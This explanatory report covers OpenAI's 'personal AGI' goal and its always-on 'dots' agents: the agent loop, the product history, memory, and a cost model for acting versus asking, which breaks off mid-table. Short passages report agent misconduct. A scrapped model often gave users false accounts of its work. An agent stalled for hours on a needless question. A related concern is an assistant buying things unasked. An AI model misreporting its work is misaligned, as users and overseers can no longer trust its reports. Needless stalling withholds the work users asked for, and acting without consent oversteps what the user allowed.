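# OpenAI's goal of a personal AI assistant for everyone

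## What OpenAI announced in June 2026

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. On 8 June 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a short plan, *Built for broad benefit* (2026). One of the plan's three goals for the company is to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", which some news outlets reported as a personal AI assistant for everyone. The closest thing to this that OpenAI has launched since is "dots", a set of always-on agents inside ChatGPT.

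### The basic terms

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model reads and writes in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one, and produces its answers one token at a time. Training is the long and expensive process that gives the model its abilities. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time someone makes a request. Providers measure inference in tokens and often charge by the token. The difference matters for a promise to everyone on Earth because a company can train one model for all its users but has to keep paying for inference for each of them. In March 2025, well before the plan, Altman named cheap and abundant inference as one of three places where he expected lasting value in AI, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. The other two were a giant consumer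 internet service and the very best research.

A chatbot answers and then waits for the next message, while an agent keeps working on the task. The model picks a step, uses a tool such as a web browser or a file, reads the result and picks the next step, until it finishes or gets stuck. A chatbot can list trains to Lyon, and an agent can go on to buy the ticket. In the same interview, Altman defined an agent as something that can work autonomously and "do a real chunk of work for you". Agents usually use many more tokens than chatbots because the model has to process the record of its earlier steps each time it chooses a new one.

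AGI is harder to define, but broadly it means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. OpenAI's own definition sets a higher bar, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* reported both this definition and a quite different one that OpenAI had agreed with Microsoft, AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Altman told Stratechery that the term had become "almost completely devalued" and that, by many people's definitions, the models of early 2025 would already count. OpenAI announced the beginning of the "AGI era" when it released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).

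The term "AGI" therefore does little to specify how capable a personal AGI has to be. Anyone with a ChatGPT account has had one for some time in the loosest sense of the term, but under OpenAI's formal definition the company is promising each person a system that outperforms most professionals at their own jobs.

### The plan of 8 June

Altman and Pachocki divide OpenAI's history into three phases. In the first, the company did research towards AGI. The second began when that research became useful outside the laboratory, and OpenAI became a product company that released its systems and learned from how people used them. The third is starting now, as the economy begins "to reshape around AI". Its main task is to bring advanced AI within reach of every person and organisation, which means making it plentiful, cheap, safe, useful and simple to operate. They write that frontier capability is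 "only part of the job" and that the larger part is turning it into tools people can use.

OpenAI listed three goals. The first is to build an automated AI researcher, a system that speeds up research and increasingly does it, while remaining steerable and accountable to people. The second is to accelerate the economy through faster science and higher productivity, and to work towards sharing the gains widely. The third is to give everyone a personal AGI. OpenAI also draws a comparison with the electrification of rural America, argues for spreading power widely, and calls for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI developers and, when necessary, slow them down.

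Only the research goal has a date. Altman and Pachocki write that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working with its own staff. They call this an internal belief. The safety reason they give for wanting it is that alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, is hard enough that researchers will need AI to help solve it.

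OpenAI (2025) had already given that date in a livestream on 28 October 2025, when it set targets of AI "research interns" by September 2026 and "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher by March of 2028". Altman also said then that the company might be totally wrong and had missed goals badly before. The June wording is weaker because it describes AI doing a significant fraction of the research alongside people, not a fully automated researcher.

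By September 2026 the company was using the stronger wording again. It announced that it had reached the intern target, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that it defined the intern as a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also reported "strong progress" towards an automated researcher by March 2028. As Fortune (2026) noted, OpenAI judged the intern target by its own metrics. It reported that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. This figure measures how much work the agents did, but not how good the work was or what share of the company's results came from it.

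### One sentence about the personal AGI

The research goal has a date, an intermediate target and at least some published numbers, but OpenAI describes the personal AGI goal in only one sentence of 23 words. It promises to give "everyone on Earth a personal AGI" so that people can benefit from a transformative technology "in whatever way they choose".

Altman and Pachocki do not define the term. They also don't give a price, a date, the countries or regions where the effort would start, or a measure for judging whether OpenAI has succeeded. Some of these gaps are ordinary in a statement of aims, but the missing measure seems to me the most serious. OpenAI could count free accounts, weekly users, or people for whom the service reliably gets things done, and the three counts would be very different.

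Elsewhere in the plan, Altman and Pachocki say they think people should be able to use AI "as much as they need, where and how they need it", which, taken literally, promises unlimited use. Their examples are mostly domestic, such as making sense of a medical bill, learning a skill, starting a small business, caring for an ageing parent, and understanding a legal or financial decision. They also write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", a line Amir (2026) used as the headline of a TechRadar report, and they leave it to people to decide what is worth doing. For a personal AGI, this implies a system that works towards goals its user has set, though the plan contains no rule for how much the system may decide alone.

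OpenAI's essay has appeared under two titles. OpenAI's page calls it "Built for broad benefit: our plan", but early reports, including NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* and 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026) in China, call it "Built to benefit everyone: our plan". The Chinese report also prints a web address containing those words, so OpenAI probably renamed the essay after publishing it. The text itself seems to have stayed the same, though small edits are possible. On 9 June, the Chinese technology site IT之家 translated long passages in *奥尔特曼宣布OpenAI进入第三发展阶段* (2026), including the three goals, the description of the third phase and the warning against automating everything, and these match the current page. A separate post with a similar title, Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), announced OpenAI's corporate restructuring in October 2025 and is unrelated to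 the three goals.

### How "personal AGI" became "personal assistant"

The first reports kept OpenAI's term, "personal AGI". IT之家 wrote of an AGI for each person in the world, and ten days later 新智元 still printed the term in English beside the Chinese. Around 20 June, reports began to describe an assistant. Tech Edition's *OpenAI outlines vision for a personal AI assistant for everyone* said OpenAI's next phase would focus on creating a "personal artificial general intelligence (AGI) assistant" for everyday tasks, work, learning and discovery. On 21 June, 鞭牛士Bianews' *OpenAI发布个人AGI愿景* (2026) made the same points in much the same order and attributed the assistant to OpenAI itself. A day later, 快科技's *OpenAI发布新路线图* (2026) put "personal AGI assistant" in quotation marks and presented it as OpenAI's explicit priority, but cited other media as its source.

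The plan does not use the word "assistant". Altman and Pachocki list the personal AGI last of three items, and the focus of the next phase is making advanced AI in general cheap and usable. Tech Edition noted that OpenAI had given no prices, launch dates or regions, and called the idea a long-term objective rather than a product people could plan to use.

Replacing "personal AGI" with "personal AI assistant" makes the goal easier to test but also smaller. Anyone can check whether an assistant books the right train or loses an email, but it can be useful without being close to AGI. A system could also outperform most professionals and still have no information about its user. "Personal AGI" includes both capability and personal fit, and a report about an assistant leaves out the requirement for AGI-level capability.

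It also rules out another reading of "in whatever way they choose". In February 2025, Altman published an essay about letting "everyone on Earth" use AGI. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) reported that one idea in the essay was to give each person a "compute budget", an allowance of computing power. People could use this allowance for an assistant, but they could equally use it to run a business or a research project. The phrase fits that idea at least as well as it fits an assistant that manages a calendar.

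Still, the journalists did not invent the assistant. OpenAI's leaders had been using the two terms almost interchangeably for months.

### Where the idea came from

In the October 2025 livestream, Altman recalled that OpenAI had once imagined AGI as an "oracular thing in the sky" that would make wonderful things for people. The newer view was that OpenAI should make tools and people should use them to create the future. Altman then described "a personal AGI that people can use anywhere", with access to other services, for help at work and in private life. This changes who has control as well as the product's design, because each user decides what to ask for instead of receiving benefits that a central system produces and somebody else passes on.

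Altman had earlier presented the personal part of the idea as a business proposition. In March 2025 he told Stratechery that people would want to sign in to other companies' services with a "personal AI that's gotten to know you over your life". Asked whether a site with a billion daily users or the most advanced model would be worth more in five years, he chose the site. That May he spoke of a "core AI subscription" for a person's life, a phrase that appears in the title of Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*. An AI that knows its user well is useful to that user and also hard to leave, so building one serves both OpenAI's commercial interest and its stated ideal.

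Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, turned the idea into a 2026 product plan in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*. Simo observed that models could do far more than most people got out of them. ChatGPT would close that gap by becoming a "personal super-assistant" that understands its user's goals, remembers context and offers help without waiting for a request. Every user would get a team of helpers for different parts of life, coordinated by the super-assistant. Simo put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week, roughly a tenth of the world's population, and said the aim was for it to be the app that delivers the most value, not the one that takes up the most time. This aim is closer to a measure of success than anything in the June plan, although Simo did not explain how OpenAI would measure value.

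Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the fullest description of a personal AGI in Kantrowitz's April 2026 interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said that chat would become "your personal assistant, your personal AGI". He described an AI that looks out for its user, knows a lot about them, shares their goals, deserves their trust and "kind of represents you in this digital world". These are mostly matters of loyalty and knowledge of one person rather than raw intelligence, and the usual definitions of AGI leave them out.

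Brockman also said that he did not expect OpenAI to have enough computing power even for its two top priorities, the personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. The company had already given up its video generator, Sora, as a product to focus its efforts. The June plan does not discuss this constraint. An automated researcher and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth would draw on the same limited computing power, and Altman and Pachocki do not say which would take priority.

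Altman and Brockman described using such a system in a joint podcast, Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. The hosts summed it up as an AI that knows your calendar and taste and buys the concert ticket without asking. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI was no longer far from a model that "just knows all of your context", including the people in your life, with access to your computer and browser. Both descriptions go well beyond the June sentence. Buying a ticket unasked also seems to conflict with the plan's principle that people set the direction, unless the user has agreed beforehand to such purchases.

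OpenAI widened its promise during the spring. On 26 April Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, gave the company's goal as putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", but said it might at times have to trade some user empowerment for more resilience against AI's risks. In a May post, reported in Telecom Live's *Sam Altman wants to ‘increase efforts on developing personal AGI’*, he named three areas where he expected AGI to matter most: scientific research, companies and people's personal goals. These correspond closely to the three goals OpenAI announced in June. By then "as many people as possible" had become "everyone on Earth", and the plan does not qualify the promise with a similar trade-off.

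IT之家's *OpenAI奥尔特曼预测* (2026) reports that at a company event in early June, Altman sorted AI products into chatbots, agents and a coming stage of "proactive AI" that runs in the background and offers help unprompted. He argued that the AI should come to people because most do not know how to use it well and find new ways of working too hard to learn. On 7 June, Goria's *OpenAI readies 'superapp' pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI would rebuild ChatGPT within weeks as a "superapp", with agents for jobs such as booking travel and managing calendars, new coding tools, and applications from partners such as Booking.com. Altman and Pachocki published their plan, which names no product, on 8 June, the same day OpenAI announced a confidential filing for a share offering.

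## How an assistant carries out tasks for its user

Dots, which OpenAI launched less than four months after the June plan, show fairly well how a personal AGI would work. A dot is a language model running in a loop with a set of tools. Coding agents and browser agents already worked this way in 2025. Since then, OpenAI has mostly changed the tools, the events that can start the loop, and how long it can run.

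### The agent loop

A language model can only produce text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a line or two in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its inputs. For example, a call might search a mailbox for the words "television receipt". Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The model then writes another call or an answer for the user.

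A complete task has seven steps, though the middle ones usually repeat many times:

1. Goal: the user states an outcome, or a schedule or event brings up an instruction that the user wrote earlier. The harness passes this to the model with a list of the available tools and any stored information about the user.
2. Plan: the model divides the goal into smaller steps, either as a written list or by choosing only the next one.
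3. Tool call: the model asks for an action, for example to open a web page, read a file or run a short program.
4. Result: the harness returns whatever came back, which may be a document, a picture of the screen or an error message.
5. Check: the model compares the result with the goal. It may have found the right lease, or last year's lease, or nothing.
6. Next step: the model carries on, changes the plan or puts a question to the user.
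7. Report: once the model judges that it has reached the goal, it tells the user what it did, and the loop ends.

OpenAI has confirmed parts of this sequence for its own products. *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an agent that breaks complex projects into smaller steps and completes them on its own. OpenAI also writes that its Computer-Using Agent, an early model for operating a screen, mouse and keyboard, clicks, scrolls and types until it judges the task finished or needs the user. How a dot writes its plan and how strictly it checks each result are inferred from how agents generally work.

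An agent can often get the same information through either a connector or a browser. A connector links the agent to another service, such as email, and returns data directly. In a browser, the model has to click through pages as a person would. ChatGPT may use a connected app, a browser or both, depending on the request, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Connectors should usually be faster and less prone to error because the model doesn't have to find buttons in an image of the page. But many shops and landlords don't offer a connector, so the agent needs a browser for those.

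Assistants are slow when they work through a screen. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the model of that name took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a set of test tasks on a computer, in a simulation of response times. The older GPT-5.6 took about 75 minutes. An agent's speed also depends on its harness, the software around the model, which OpenAI made faster too. Few people would watch an agent click through a screen for 40 minutes, so it makes sense for it to work in the background and come back with a result.

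The weakest part of the loop is probably its end, because the model that did the work often also judges whether it is finished. In spring 2026 OpenAI added a "goal" command to Codex, its coding agent. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, explains that the command keeps Codex looping until it evaluates the goal as complete or has spent its token budget. The budget prevents endless runs, but it doesn't prevent the model from stopping because it wrongly judges the goal complete. The final report can also be wrong. Newton (2026), in *OpenAI connects the Dots*, notes that the day before dots launched, OpenAI announced it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it often gave users false accounts of the work it had done. Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned.

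An agent can also stop too soon. In November, Willison (2026) relayed a complaint from the developer Theo Browne, who had asked GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new level for the video game Outer Wilds. After two hours, Browne found the run "blocked" on a question about which of two video file names an internal reviewing program used. Browne could not have known the answer, and the agent could presumably have found it in its own files. When an assistant works unattended, a needless question can hold up the task for hours because the user may not see it.

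### What the earlier agents added

Before July 2025, OpenAI had two separate agents, Operator and Deep Research. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* explained that Operator could use websites but not analyse data, while Deep Research could gather and analyse information but not interact with websites. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, combining both abilities on one virtual computer. The agent had a visual browser, a simpler text browser, a terminal for running commands and direct access to other programs' interfaces. Connectors linked it to services such as Gmail.

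The shared computer kept track of the work across these tools, so the agent could turn figures from a website into slides without the user copying anything over. One of the sample requests in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) was to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue at MIT, the agent signed every request it sent to a website so the site could verify that it came from ChatGPT. Organisations could also build their own connectors with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to other software.

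ChatGPT agent could repeat a finished task on a schedule, but every task still began with a user's request. Isa Fulford, who helped build the agent, pointed this out in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* and said that in future it should also act without being asked. Fulford also expected memory and personalisation to be very important.

Workspace agents, which OpenAI introduced on 22 April 2026, were a step in that direction, though only for organisations. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how someone on a team explains a recurring job, and ChatGPT helps define the steps, connect the tools and test the result. The agent then belongs to the team. It runs on Codex in the cloud, with a workspace for files, code and memory, and can start on a schedule or pick up requests in Slack, the workplace messaging service. One of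 OpenAI's examples gathers data every Friday, draws charts and writes a summary. OpenAI's accounting team has another that does part of the work of closing the books each month and prepares the working papers a reviewer needs to check it.

The main change from ChatGPT agent was that a whole team could share one agent. One person could build it, and colleagues could then use and correct it in ChatGPT or Slack. Ankur Bhatt of the software company Rippling told OpenAI that integrations, memory and user experience were harder parts of building an agent than the model. A sales consultant there had built an agent without help from engineers, and Bhatt said it took over work that used to take sales staff five to six hours a week. OpenAI chose to quote this customer, so the saving is not a typical figure, but Bhatt's remark about what makes agents hard to build fits the products that followed.

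OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026 for both individual subscribers and organisations. It can work on one project for hours. Its Scheduled Tasks can run once, repeat at set times, respond to an event or watch for changes. For example, a user can have it check several websites each morning and send a report, or update a presentation whenever feedback arrives by email. On a desktop computer, it can also use the user's files and apps, clicking and typing in the background. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* notes that people can start a task on a phone and continue it later at a desk.

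OpenAI later gave ChatGPT Work a browser on a separate computer in the cloud. The agent can fill in forms after the user closes their laptop, and it pauses when it needs an answer, a confirmation or a sign-in. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes how this setup lets the agent use websites that require a login without revealing the user's credentials to the model.

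OpenAI's evidence for ChatGPT Work comes from its own staff and selected customers. For example, it says its finance team cut monthly closing and forecasting from days to hours, but it gives no error rate and no comparison with another method. The promise of hours of work also covers only how long the assistant can run, and a long run can still end without a usable result, as Browne's did.

### What surrounds the model in dots

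Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, presents dots as the next step after ChatGPT Work because they stay around when the user closes the chat. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". Technically, they combine parts that already existed. Each agent has a name, a single continuing conversation and ongoing responsibility for its user's affairs, whereas ChatGPT Work handled a series of separate jobs.

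Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through add-ons called plugins. Users can open the cloud computer at any time to watch the agent work, and can also let it operate their own laptop (Riley, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, 2026). To set one up, the user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026).

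"Always-on" probably means that the cloud computer and the stored context stay available and that something starts the loop when there is work. Running the model constantly would be expensive, since every token costs OpenAI money. The trigger can be a message from the user, a set time, or an event in a connected app, such as a new post in a channel. On the day it launched dots, OpenAI began to let supported plugins start a ChatGPT automation when such an event occurs. It announced this for ChatGPT's automations in general, so its use by dots is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Riley reports that dots inside OpenAI start to investigate as soon as somebody reports a software bug in Slack.

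A dot can also start work without a task. During this work, which OpenAI calls proactive research, the dot can read the user's connected apps but cannot send messages or change anything in them. It decides what to bring up based largely on what it remembers about the user.

People can reach their dot in ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, also lists voice calls for people who want to think aloud. In late October, OpenAI began testing text messages with some American subscribers. The dot uses the same memory and plugins by text as in the app, and it can text the user first when it has an update. Context also carries over between the other channels, so a user can begin a project in ChatGPT and pass it to colleagues in Slack without explaining it again.

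The loop depends on these channels because an agent that works for hours without supervision needs a way to ask its user questions. If a question sits in an unopened app, all the work that depends on the answer has to wait. A text message will usually reach the user sooner, but it also lets the assistant interrupt them anywhere.

OpenAI has previewed specialist dots for employers. Each has its own identity and login and is assigned to one job, such as procurement or invoice processing. They are less relevant to a personal AGI because they serve an organisation's goals instead of one person's.

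### A refund, step by step

When OpenAI opened dots to more subscribers on 2 December, it listed several everyday tasks a dot would do. In one, a TV that the user bought a few weeks ago is now on sale for $300 less. The dot notices, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes this example in a single sentence, so most of the detail has to come from what OpenAI has written about the tools, or from inference.

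| Step | What would happen | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user has asked for nothing; the dot is looking for ways to help | OpenAI describes such unprompted help; a specific aim of saving money is inference |
| Plan | Look for recent purchases, then compare what the user paid with current prices | Inference |
| Tool call | Search the user's email for the receipt and open the shop's page in the browser | OpenAI documents both tools; their use here is inference |
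| Result | The TV now costs $300 less | OpenAI's example |
| Check | Read the price-match policy and compare it with the date, model and seller on the receipt | OpenAI mentions the policy; the comparison is inference |
| Next step | Ask the user, then start the refund request after approval | OpenAI's example |
| Report | Tell the user how the shop answered | Inference |

The first difficulty is getting the necessary information. The dot needs a record of the purchase, most likely a receipt in a connected mailbox. If the user paid in a shop and took home a paper receipt, the dot may have no record. It also has to detect that the price fell. It might revisit the shop's page from time to time, or the shop might send an advertisement that mentions the same TV, and OpenAI's sentence is compatible with both.

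Checking the policy is tricky because shops usually attach conditions to a price match, such as a deadline after the purchase, an identical model number or the exclusion of outside sellers on the same website. Many of these deadlines fall around "a few weeks" after the purchase. A dot that reads only the policy's headline could therefore ask its user to approve a request the shop will refuse. One such mistake would do little damage, but after several the user will probably stop reading the suggestions.

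The dot asks for approval before it goes from reading to acting. It can find the receipt, look up the price and read the policy within the read-only limits of proactive research, but a refund request sends the user's details to a shop, so the user must consent first. After the user agrees, the dot would probably fill in a form in its cloud browser or write an email, and it might have to pause again for a sign-in. OpenAI also automatically reviews actions that could affect a user's accounts or share information.

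OpenAI promises only that the dot will start the request. The shop may refuse, ask for a photograph of the receipt or take a week to reply. To complete the request, the dot would have to end one run of the loop and begin another when the shop replies, which event triggers make possible. Getting the $300 back depends on this, and it is unclear whether dots do it reliably for refunds.

According to Riley, the dot has already done something similar for an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. It detected the omission, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it, following the same steps as in the refund case. This task was easier than the refund because the dot did not have to interpret a shop's rules and all the necessary information was presumably in the tester's own files.

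### Newton's trial and Evans's criticism

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried dots on launch day. He had had access for only a couple of hours, and he disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. His dot, which he named Kicker, worked in the background while he wrote his column.

Most of the jobs were small. Kicker turned down a radio invitation that clashed with another appointment, drafted an email to a lawyer about a holiday policy and answered questions from a bookkeeper. The most demanding job was a form from an insurance broker, who wanted to know, among other things, how many floors Newton's new office building had and whether it had sprinklers. Kicker found the lease, searched city websites, went through budget documents and asked Newton several questions. It found answers to all but two of the broker's questions. The loop is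 most useful for jobs like this, where no single source holds the answers and the agent has to work out what is still missing after each search.

Newton then asked what else needed doing. Kicker drafted an agenda from a team meeting transcript, prepared notes for a panel and, with permission, emailed Newton's speaking agent about a possible scheduling conflict.

*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarizes the column, in which Newton estimated that Kicker did about two hours of work in return for roughly 15 minutes of Newton's effort. Nobody timed Newton doing the same jobs without help, so the two hours are a guess. Errors could also reduce the time saved. If Kicker put a wrong detail on the insurance form, Newton might learn of it only when making a claim. OpenAI tells users to review consequential work.

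The trial lasted about as long as the work Kicker supposedly replaced would have taken Newton. Kicker may therefore not have been much faster than he would have been, and the gain may have come mainly from having the jobs done while he worked on his column. That is still very useful to someone with many such jobs. Newton had just co-founded a podcast company, with budgets, agreements and other unfamiliar paperwork arriving every week, and described himself as an ideal customer for this kind of agent. A person with few documents and little correspondence would have less to hand over, and the ratio doesn't show how well a dot would work for them.

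The technology analyst Benedict Evans found the messages in OpenAI's launch video "rather confused", with "hardcore startup software-engineer use-cases randomly mixed with wedding planning". The same mix appears elsewhere. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements and budgeting next to debugging computer systems, and Altman told the launch audience they could delegate to a dot as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff". Evans also objected to the childish characters. Newton, who liked the product, gave his dot googly eyes and a bow tie but would have preferred something less cute for software that requests access to a bank account.

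Evans was criticising how OpenAI presented the product, and that problem remains even if the loop is general. OpenAI could make a fair case for the engineering, since the tools that completed Newton's insurance form would also work for comparing wedding venues, and a product that lets people use AI "in whatever way they choose" can hardly have a single purpose. But most people do not have a chief of staff and have little practice in delegating. They need some idea of what to hand over before the loop can do much for them, unless the assistant finds the work by itself.

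OpenAI seems to have moved towards household tasks since then. Its December examples begin with an internet bill, the TV refund and an apartment search, though they also include finding leads for a small business. All the tasks Newton described from his trial were office work, while the June plan's examples of what people would do with AI were mostly things like medical bills and the care of an ageing parent.

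## How the assistant remembers its user and decides when to act

A dot that looks for work on its own needs a way to judge when to act and a record of its user, which comes mostly from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a new dot begins with context from ChatGPT's memory and then learns how its user likes to work. That context includes past conversations with the coding agent Codex, as Сизов reports in *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus* (2026). A dot therefore starts with far more context about someone who has used ChatGPT for years than about a new user, for whom it has almost none.

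### How memory works

ChatGPT's memory is text about the user that OpenAI stores outside the language model. In a new conversation, the software around the model picks out the text that seems relevant and places it alongside the user's message. The model then processes "the user is vegetarian" much as it would if the user had just typed it. Remembering something doesn't change the model, because training set its internal values before its release, and they are the same for every user.

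According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, this text can come from past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's ChatGPT library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Saved memories are short notes that ChatGPT stores separately from the chats, either because the user asked it to or because the detail seemed useful. Custom instructions are standing directions that the user writes.

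ChatGPT looks for stored context when that is likely to improve the answer, rather than searching all of it for every reply. It may also use the context to word a web search, for example by adding the user's city to a query about restaurants. Below the answer, it may list the chats, files or emails it drew on, though OpenAI warns that the list can be incomplete.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, gives an example. A user asks what to buy to get automatic flash exposure under water. Without memory, ChatGPT lists every part the setup might need and leaves the user to work out which ones fit together. With memory, it recalls which camera, housing and two makes of flash the user has, so the user doesn't have to type the model names again. It then recommends one particular trigger and warns that probably no single trigger will work fully with both flashes.

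ChatGPT's memory can fail because it never stored a detail or because it stored the detail but didn't retrieve it. The user sees the same generic answer in both cases and can't easily tell which happened.

### Dreaming

When OpenAI launched memory in April 2024, ChatGPT wrote notes only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Such a note went stale once the trip was over, but ChatGPT kept it until somebody corrected it. Notes could also contradict one another, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted by the technology site Thurrott.

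In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that works out what to remember from a user's chat history without an explicit request. It was not good enough to use alone, so OpenAI ran it alongside the saved notes. Dreaming V3, which OpenAI began to release on 4 June 2026, replaces the saved notes as the main form of memory. It combines information from many conversations into one description of the user, which it keeps revising. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel.

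The revisions are meant to keep notes from going stale. For example, the note "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip ends. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user who has returned to California asks for take-out that is still open tonight. Without the revision, ChatGPT suggests 24-hour places in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on Sunday morning. With the updated memory, it lists restaurants near the user's home with their closing times.

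OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows the user's preferences and accounts for the passage of time. The factual recall prompts need a detail from earlier chats, and an answer succeeds if it uses that detail correctly. Glasp's *Your AI Is Dreaming About You* reports that success on this internal test rose from 41.5% with the saved memories of 2024 to 82.8% with Dreaming V3. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* puts the 2025 system at 67.9% and also reports gains from 2025 to 2026 on preferences (55.3% to 71.3%) and on accuracy over time (52.2% to 75.1%). The 2024 system scored only 9.4% on questions where time mattered, according to AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*. This is probably because saved notes did not update as time passed.

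The trend is probably more informative than the scores, because OpenAI wrote the questions and a different set could have been easier or harder. Some of the gain may come from better language models rather than better memory. Even at 82.8%, ChatGPT fails about one recall question in six, and it is less reliable on tasks that depend on several memories. If a task needs three facts and ChatGPT has an independent 82.8% chance of using each correctly, it gets all three right about 57% of the time.

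The tests also mostly reward ChatGPT for using what it remembers, though a user who asks for holiday ideas may not want to hear about an illness they mentioned in March. OpenAI counts explicit requests such as "don't bring up Stan again" among the preferences ChatGPT should follow, but most people won't make such a request for every subject they want to avoid.

The scores are for memory on the paid Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI says it could offer free users a version of dreaming that was good enough and practical at scale only after it cut the computing power needed to serve them to about a fifth of its earlier level. The free version matters most to OpenAI's promise to everyone on Earth, and it may not score as well.

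Glasp objects that Dreaming V3 has made the record of a person's life harder to inspect than it was under the old system, which kept a list that users could read. The objection seems right, even though the list worked much less well as a memory. Users can still read and correct a summary, ask ChatGPT what it remembers and, where OpenAI offers the option, go back to the list. But OpenAI says the summary can omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary, or that come from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually.

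Errors in the record matter more once an assistant acts on it. A restaurant tip for the wrong city is a nuisance that the user notices at once. If a dot orders groceries for delivery to an old address, the user may only find out when the groceries don't arrive.

### From morning briefings to watching for changes

OpenAI's first big step towards an assistant that acts without being asked was Pulse, which it released in September 2025 as a preview for Pro subscribers on phones. Pulse did research overnight, based on saved memories, past chats and feedback from the user, and delivered a set of short cards in the morning. A user who had been planning a trip might find restaurant suggestions, and one who had connected a calendar might find a draft agenda for a meeting that day. Users could say what they wanted more or less of.

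Pulse could inform people but not act for them, so a bad guess wasted little more than a few seconds of reading. It delivered everything at once in the morning, which made it easy to ignore but useless for anything that couldn't wait until then.

ChatGPT Work's scheduled tasks removed that delay, but only for things the user had asked the agent to watch. The Next Web reported that users also decided when the agent checked in with them and when it needed their approval.

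Dots can watch a web page or an account for a price drop or a changed schedule. In December OpenAI promised that they would also "find ways to help before you ask". One of its examples was a dot that catches an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the same job as a standing assignment from the user. A user who has asked a dot to watch the bill has already agreed to hear about it, but a dot that starts by itself has to infer from memory that the user would want to.

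### Acting, asking or staying silent

Suppose a dot has found a cheaper internet plan. It can switch the user to the plan, ask first or keep quiet. A simple calculation compares the three choices with four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the user wants the action.
- *b* is the benefit if they do.
- *h* is the harm if the dot acts and they don't.
- *a* is the cost of interrupting them with a question.

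If the dot neither asks nor acts, the value to the user is zero. If it asks, the interruption always subtracts *a*, and the user gets the benefit *b* only if they want the action, which has probability *p*, so the average value is *pb* − *a*. If it acts without asking, there is no interruption, but an unwanted action does harm *h*, so the average value is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*.

Asking is therefore better than staying silent when *pb* > *a*. Acting without asking is better than asking when (1 − *p*)*h* < *a*, meaning the expected harm of a wrong guess is smaller than the burden of a question.

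The internet bill example assumes a 90% chance that the user wants to switch, a $120 saving over a year, $50 of harm from an unwanted switch and $1 of harm from interrupting the user. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from OpenAI or any measurement.

| Choice | Average value | Internet bill |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | $0 |
| Ask first | *pb* − *a* | 0.9 × $120 − $1 = $107 |
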